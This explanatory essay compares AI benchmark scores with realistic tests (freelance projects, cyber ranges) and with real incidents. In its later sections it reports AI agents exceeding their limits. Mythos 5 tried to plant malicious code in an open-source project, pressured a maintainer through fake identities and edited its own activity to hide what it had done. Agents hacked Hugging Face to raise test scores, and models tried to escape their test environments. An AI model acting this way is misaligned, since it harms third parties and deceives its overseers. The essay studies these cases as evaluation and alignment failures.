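Some researchers give AI systems whole jobs instead of questions, so that they don't have to guess what a score means in practice. The job may be a project that a client once paid a person to do, or an attack on a simulated company network. These tests cost more to build and mark than exams, and they still leave out parts of real jobs and attacks. But a system has to plan, carry out many steps and deliver a result that works, so comparing its results with its benchmark scores is a fairly direct way to check whether the benchmarks track real-world capabilities.

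### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to a table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same table lists scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

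Scores like this tend to rise slowly at first and then quickly. If the index follows the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for benchmarks, and the best agents' underlying ability rose steadily over the 13 months, the best score halfway through would have been about 12%. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first half in a straight line would have predicted 21% by November 2026, about half the actual score.

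Few freelance projects involve weapons or hacking, so the index is relevant here mainly because it tests whether models with high benchmark scores can finish a job. In 2025 they mostly couldn't. The test is strict because work slightly worse than the professional's counts as a failure, even if the client could fix it in ten minutes. A low score therefore doesn't mean that an agent is useless to the person directing it.

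### Research held to an employer's standard

Research tasks bear more directly on danger, because developers treat the ability to automate AI research as a dangerous capability in itself. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

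The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. An ordinary benchmark can't reveal the last weakness, because the question writer has already decided what matters. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A laboratory that let a model choose which of its own results to pursue would presumably have the same problem.

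Despite these results, the models may be close to speeding up research. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and a draft that scores 82% may save a researcher a lot of time. The test also reflects one small organisation's idea of good work, and Epoch's research on trends in AI differs from designing and training models.

The two models ranked in the opposite order on a second test of professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including biology, cybersecurity, chip design and "recursive self-improvement", or AI that builds better AI. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though Kan and colleagues considered it bad at software engineering.

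The two companies' previous models had a similar split, which may explain the disagreement. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If the newer models have the same strengths, which one scores higher depends largely on the mix of tasks. A realistic test can therefore give as incomplete a picture as an exam. A developer who wants to judge how close a model is to automating AI research would need tasks from AI research, and a high average over eleven professions would be a weak substitute.

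### Hacking puzzles

In a capture-the-flag task, a system has to exploit a weakness in a program or website to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. AISI has 96 such tasks, which its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides into four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone like a data analyst with no security background, and the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

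AI agents have also beaten most human teams in open competitions. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that competed in a 48-hour contest about industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. It solved 32 of the 34 puzzles and finished sixth among more than 1,000 teams, even though its developers stopped it halfway through. But people fetched the puzzles, submitted the answers and gave the agent a few hints.

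One of those puzzles, which came with a hint about "string theory", suggests how far such a result is from attacking a power plant. The agent took the hint literally, ran a standard command that lists the readable strings of text in a file, and had the flag in under seven minutes. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a second paper about the agent, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) argue that contests of this kind no longer measure real security skill and should be replaced by ones in which each team attacks the others while defending its own systems. Their company sells the agent and reports that it leads in that format too, so they have an interest in the change. But they cite a large collection of security tests on which AI succeeded at 70% of knowledge tasks and only 20% to 40% of multi-step attacks, a gap that supports their argument.

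### Simulated networks

A real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines, but a capture-the-flag test usually covers one skill at a time. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* describes how AISI responded to the limits of these tests by building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network. The table shows how many times each model finished. The figures come from AISI, except GPT-5.5's earlier result, which comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

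| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, earlier result | 2 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

These counts are rough because each version had only ten runs. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still beat the older by 6 to 3 or more about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower three times, which makes a real improvement more likely.

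Cooling Tower also shows that a range's theme can be a poor guide to what a result measures. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that network, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The contest that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues entered doesn't show that an agent could attack such equipment either, because many of its puzzles involved analyzing logs, network recordings or suspicious files, which is closer to investigating an attack than to carrying one out.

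### Steady on puzzles, a jump on the ranges

AISI said Mythos Preview showed continued improvement on puzzles and significant improvement on the ranges. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview also finished the whole attack three times, which Opus 4.6 had never done.

A modest gain in skill can produce such a jump when an attack has many steps. Suppose every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. A model that fails 4.7% of the time at each step would average 16 steps and finish the whole attack in 22% of runs. A model that fails 2.4% of the time would average 22 steps and finish in 46%. Halving the failure rate therefore roughly doubles the chance of a complete takeover. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score only from 95.3% to 97.6%.

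Both models finished less often than this calculation implies. The later steps may be harder than the earlier ones, though with so few runs the shortfall could also be chance.

Saturation is another reason the puzzles showed a smaller gain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking skill. Sceptics had replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on many tests. Epoch found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Epoch also combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

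Much of Mythos Preview's lead showed up on AISI's ranges, but much of it also appeared on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which are collections of real software flaws that a model has to exploit one at a time, starting from a description of each. These tests are less like a full attack than the ranges are, but they still showed the jump. The ranges may therefore have revealed it partly because they were hard enough, and not only because they were realistic. A hard test can quickly become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released only months later, gives its ExploitBench score as 100%.

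Scores on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attacks from the testing company Irregular, also varied widely between models in the first half of 2026. Claude Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, according to Epoch's compilation of the developers' reports. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark finished none.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it contains no route that AISI left for the attacker. AISI published the first results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

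AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately administered parts, for office work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run software that looks for signs of attack. The model started with a computer connected to the network but no login details. AISI told it only its goal, which was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research part. This would give the model control of the Windows machines there.

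| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges.

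GPT-6 Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but their ordinary benchmark scores gave little indication of so large a difference. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. At the rate Epoch gave when it launched the index, that gap would correspond to less than one doubling of METR's time horizon. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true gap on Zero Energy may be smaller than the results suggest, because AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

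The result is also unusually close to a developer's own definition of danger. OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, its highest level. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that one criterion for this level is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support the rating. The evaluators saw the model do something very like what this criterion describes, so the main uncertainty is whether it could do the same to a real company.

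### What the ranges leave out

The largest omission from these tests is active defenders. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have none, and they also have few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy adds automatic protection, but nobody monitored or responded to its alerts. In April, AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. It has not yet published a result from one, so its tests cannot show whether a model could stay hidden or keep its access once somebody started looking for it.

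The ranges also leave out most of the work of breaking into a network. AISI intended Zero Energy to include more of this work than its older ranges, but a mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9 reports that the next version will have one starting point outside the network and another inside.

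Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) claims that one leading model completed all seven attack stages in its index, including reconnaissance, getting in and taking control, against a real network without help. If this is right, getting in is not much of a barrier for the best systems. But Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, and in the report it urges that government to spend more on AI for attack and defence. One model's success against one network is also weak evidence of how often such attacks would work elsewhere.

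Other simplifications in Zero Energy made the attack easier. According to Zorz, AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the network ran software that lacked the latest security updates. The network's small size gives an attacker less to search through, but also fewer ways in, since there are no cloud services and no employees to deceive.

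AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what most users could do with the released version. It also kept internet access off because it had seen agents act beyond the test in an earlier exercise with seven models and 122 runs.

In other respects the test probably understates what is possible, and AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better software around the model or a skilled person directing it might each have improved the results. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

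### What an attack costs and how often it works

News reports about Zero Energy mostly gave the time and cost of the fastest run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with a run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, though it also gives the medians. The typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some reports also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building one. Nobody has reported how long a human team would need to break into Zero Energy.

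Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues complain more broadly that leading developers publish hacking scores without saying how much time, money or text the model used. They found that Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 allowed up to 30 attempts at some puzzles. Success on the thirtieth attempt may look the same in a table as success on the first. Their own product is a cheap hacking model, so they benefit from cost comparisons, but the complaint is fair. AISI's report on Zero Energy is more useful than most because it gives the time, tokens and money used.

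Cost can also distinguish models when success rates no longer do. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved every completed run, but the newer model did so for 61% less.

How much reliability matters depends on the defenders. Against a network that nobody watches, an attacker can simply try again. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, if the runs are independent. Now suppose that every failed attempt carries a chance d of alerting somebody who shuts the attacker out for good. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of ever succeeding is

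q / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − d)).

With q at 30% and d at 50%, this is only 46%, however many attempts the attacker pays for. With q at 95%, it is 97%. Going from three successes in ten attempts to twelve in twelve mainly saves the attacker money on an undefended range, but on a defended network it could decide whether the attack works at all.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is still a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. q would also be lower on a network with defenders, by an amount these tests don't measure.

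### Open-weight models do worse on the ranges

GLM-5.2 was further behind the leading models on the ranges than on the puzzles, and the difference was larger for another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did about as well on 70 of AISI's puzzles as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model released five months earlier. But on The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released two months before Opus 4.5 and had not been among the best models at hacking.

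AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence here than the puzzles, because it has few ranges. It also can't tell why a model stops where it does. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

The reason open-weight models fail matters because they are cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. That many attempts could make up for a low success rate if V4-Pro's failures are mostly bad luck, but not if it lacks a skill that the attack requires.

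AISI measured an overall lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If a seven-month lag held, an open-weight model would complete The Last Ones in November 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview first did. But AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

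### When realistic tests lag and when they catch up

Scores on realistic tests lag behind benchmark scores while a model is good at most parts of a job but unreliable at a few, because a client or an attacker often gets nothing until the whole job works. Realistic scores can therefore rise very quickly once the model becomes more reliable at those few parts, so the size of the lag is a poor guide to how long it will last.

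How soon results on a realistic test catch up with benchmark scores seems to depend on whether the model can tell that it has failed. In hacking it usually can, because a password either works or doesn't, so it can try something else. In Epoch's research tasks, the models got no signal that they had missed the main finding. GPT-6.2 Astra took both the Zero Energy and Epoch tests, whose results date from November 2026. It solved every run of the Zero Energy test but met Epoch's standard on none of the research tasks. Other differences between the tests, including how strict Epoch's standard was, could explain some of that contrast.

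For some decisions, realistic tests can be more informative than benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored four points apart on a general index, and only the cyber range showed that one of them could take over a hardened network. A government that relied on the index would have underestimated the change in capability.

A realistic test takes so long to build that it may be out of date when it is finished. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. In February, it estimated that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would slightly more than double in five months, so models could complete a range designed for twice their current level as soon as it opened. AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

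## Records of what deployed systems have done

Reports of what AI has done to real networks and software are a useful check on test scores, because real networks have staff who respond to alarms and are not designed to test a model. These reports are still few, and most come from companies that sell AI or protection against it.

### Attackers who used AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacking group, which it believes worked for the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. Claude sometimes made up login details or reported public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

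Realistic tests would have suggested that models weren't ready for the attacks Anthropic detected in September 2025. No model took over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, until April 2026. But a model has to complete all 32 steps of that test alone, whereas the hackers could make the hardest decisions themselves. They also had about thirty targets and needed only a few to be vulnerable. A model's failure on one simulated network is therefore poor evidence that a skilled group couldn't use that model to break into real ones.

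The case is better evidence of automation than of uplift. A state-backed group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI, though nobody knows how many.

Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real attacks. That evidence comes largely from AI companies' own security analyses. A company can see how people use models on its servers, but not how they use open-weight models on their own computers, so the known cases probably overrepresent attackers who used the leading commercial models.

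Governments and companies expect many more attacks. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be close: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). Two months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed a letter giving a similar warning about hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Both warnings are forecasts rather than records of what AI has done, and some of the companies that signed the letter sell cyber defences.

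### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral, a security startup, said in October 2026 that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. The agents got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

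The two companies disagree about how much this matters. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Washington Post's account, gives both sides. Cathedral says its agents reached meeting records, salary details and internal messages about advanced models, and that ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic confirms limited access, including to some customers' contact details, but says the agents did not reach model weights, its AI systems' code or customers' conversations with Claude. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its data access to an absolute minimum.

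Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. His opinion is the most useful one available because Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

By October, AISI had already seen a model take over a simulated company network, so a successful break-in was not surprising. Cathedral's earlier failure is more interesting, because it spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, at least by Anthropic's account, and then got past a different set of defences within hours. No score for the agents alone could have predicted both results. The headline figure of 12 hours also seems to leave out the failed days, much as reports on AISI's Zero Energy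 range led with the fastest run.

The intrusion also involved a defender who responded, which AISI's ranges have lacked. Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This limited the intrusion but did not prevent it. A criminal who wanted only the salary records might not have minded losing access afterwards, but a spy who hoped to stay for months would have failed.

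### Tests that reached real targets

Some of the best-documented cases began as tests. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on a hacking challenge. It had switched off the developers' misuse filters and left internet access on so that the models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

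In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance stopped the agents.

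AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. It could not have predicted the behaviour from its hacking scores, which measure whether a model can attack the target it is given, not whether it will pick others. But the scores did give AISI a reason to be more careful. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable.

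Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. If both models were equally likely to do this and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur about 2% of the time. But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

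A record of cheating on tests would not have predicted which model behaved worse, either. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated unusually often in METR's tests, but in AISI's runs Mythos 5 behaved much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Looking for a forbidden shortcut in a coding test and deceiving a stranger may be quite different tendencies, or each may depend heavily on the task.

The task was partly to blame, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the test. But Mythos 5 also acted this way in some runs where it had the correct instructions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that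 an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results.

The incident complicates the usual threat models, which start with a person who wants to do harm, because nobody at AISI wanted to attack that project. AISI (2026) therefore examined it partly as a failure of alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend and respects the limits they set. A model with the same hacking score but better alignment would presumably have been much less dangerous in the same test.

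In another case from July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and attacked the company to improve their performance on the test. OpenAI has since said that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

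An evaluator would rightly throw out any points the agents gained this way, but the score would not reflect their ability to break into a real company that was not expecting them. The Hugging Face case is therefore stronger evidence of hacking ability than a high score on the test would have been. It is weaker evidence of what customers could do, because the test involved an unreleased model.

Anthropic found four cases of its own in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an evaluation partner had accidentally connected its tests to the internet.

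In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real organisation's systems. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, a test that requires taking over a whole network, and that result alone could have wrongly suggested that the model was not yet a threat to real organisations. Getting into a system is easier than taking over a whole network, and some organisations are far easier to enter than others. Failing a test would rule out danger only if the test were as easy as the weakest target worth attacking.

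### Flaws in software and cryptography

An AI system can be much better at finding security flaws than at exploiting them, as Claude Opus 4.6 was with Firefox. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the browser, reported that the model had found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as highly severe. When Anthropic had the model try several hundred times to turn flaws into working attacks, it succeeded in only two cases, and only with some of the browser's protections removed.

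Mozilla's confirmation makes this stronger evidence than a benchmark result. The flaws were new, so the model could not have memorised them, and the people who judged them would have had to fix them. But a count of confirmed flaws doesn't show how many remained. A mediocre model could match a very good one's count if the code it examined was less carefully written.

The most serious findings so far have been in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other targeted a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

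Some of these results are easier for outsiders to check than others. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only makes an attack faster. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

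On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, working independently, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Both made the discovery while testing models they had not released. NIST's newer post-quantum standards are not affected. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. Both told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

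Outsiders therefore can't check these results by running code, as they can with HAWK. However, The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies have also sped up their move to the newer standards. They had planned it for several years from now but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and a company is unlikely to take on that much work just for publicity.

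It is unclear what test scores had led people to expect in this case. Models had become very good at mathematics, and Mythos Preview had already weakened HAWK, so such a finding was plausible. But the companies have not named the affected algorithms or published scores linking the discovery to a level of ability. The models were also unreleased, so scores for the models on sale would have lagged behind the abilities of those the companies already had.

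An average score is also a poor guide to discoveries, because a discovery needs to happen only once. Suppose a model finds a flaw in one attempt out of every 1,000. It would score 0.1% on a benchmark, and most people would call it incapable. With 3,000 independent attempts, it would have a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. If checking whether an attack works takes little effort, the failed attempts use up only computing time. After that, anyone who learns the method can use it, including people who could never have found it themselves.

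### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

Developers can study their own staff to see whether AI speeds up AI research, without waiting for an incident. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at the company in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

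These two figures measure very different things. Suppose people did as much as before and Claude's work came on top of it. If Claude's share of the total is s, the total would be

1/(1 − s)

times as large as before. A 90% share of the code would mean ten times as much code. A 26% share of the research would mean only 1.35 times as much research. Writing code is one part of research, and once it becomes cheap, the remaining parts determine the pace.

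The amount of code is a particularly unreliable guide to the speed of research. According to the filing, engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's earlier figure for the second quarter was eight times the level of 2021 to 2024. Research can hardly have sped up more than fivefold in one quarter, so either the two figures count code differently or much of the new code matters less than the old.

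The 26% figure is more relevant to a threshold on automated research, but Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models. In Epoch AI's test of real work, models preferred their own output to better work by people, so they may also overstate how much they lead projects. Leading is also a matter of degree when a person sets the goal and checks the result.

In November, none of the six models in Epoch's test met the standard for employees on any research task. This can be consistent with Anthropic's figure, because Epoch gave models a fixed set of tasks and judged what they delivered, while Anthropic's staff can choose work that suits Claude and correct its output along the way. Epoch's result would have led people to expect no contribution from unsupervised models, but Anthropic's figure is for supervised work. If both are roughly right, a model can speed up research well before it passes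 a test of doing research alone.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may still be the most important part of the record. A constant bias in the ratings would distort both figures but could hardly produce such a large rise. The bias might have grown, though, if newer models rate their own work more favourably. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a sample from each of the two months.

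### Why the biological record says so little

No biological attack involving AI has been publicly confirmed, although OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists in April 2025. The lack of a confirmed attack is almost no evidence that the models are harmless, though it might surprise someone who treats the score as a direct measure of danger.

Very few people try to make biological weapons. If ten untrained people had secretly tried since 2025, each with the roughly 5% chance of success that novices with AI had in Active Site's laboratory trial, there would be a 60% chance that all ten failed. If AI had instead raised each person's chance to 15%, there would still be a 20% chance that all ten failed. The actual number of attempts may be far lower than ten, and if nobody tried, the record would look the same however capable the models were.

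A new hacking ability will show up in the record much sooner than a new biological one, because people attempt hacks constantly, often for money, and can try again within minutes. The absence of recorded biological attacks may also be partly due to safeguards that several developers added in 2025. If the safeguards work, that absence reflects them rather than the models' capabilities. Copies of an equally capable open-weight model would not have the same protection.

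Failed plots would be more informative, since a plan that AI had improved might still fail in the laboratory. But a person who gives up has no reason to tell anyone, and police and intelligence agencies may keep what they find secret. Developers can see suspicious requests, but many of those will come from students, novelists and researchers, so counting them measures curiosity more than ability.

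### From incidents to a rate

A single confirmed case proves that something is possible more convincingly than any benchmark can, but it does not show how often it would happen. Anthropic initially found three incidents (about one per 47,000 transcripts) in a search of about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in about one run in five. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, and neither is the rate for ordinary use, because both depend on the models, the tasks and what the investigators counted.

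Counts without a denominator are even harder to interpret. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something problematic. The total includes failed attempts and tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not solve any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, while 10,000 runs would produce 150.

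Investigators also miss cases. Anthropic's first search overlooked the January incident, and the company found it only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe. AISI has rechecked about 40,000 of its old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Both organisations keep full logs of their own tests. A company whose network an AI agent has entered may never detect the intrusion, or may detect it without learning that an AI was responsible.

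No published study seems to compare models' benchmark scores with the number of incidents they cause. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews hacking benchmarks alongside the first reports on the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, and warns that the benchmark results do not estimate the risk of real incidents.

Comparing models' benchmark scores with the number of incidents they are involved in could easily give the wrong answer, because developers restrict the models that worry them most. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, for defensive security work. Suppose 5,000 criminals each make one attack with a weak, freely available model that succeeds 1% of the time, while ten people each make one with a restricted model that succeeds 30% of the time. The weak model would lead to about 50 break-ins and the strong one to about three. The more capable model would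 look safer, although each attack with it was 30 times as likely to succeed.

A fair comparison would require knowing how many attacks were attempted with each model, what safeguards were in place, and how well the targets defended themselves. Criminals won't report their attempts. Companies could approximate the number for their own models by publishing how many attacks they detected and how many succeeded, but both counts would omit attacks they failed to detect.
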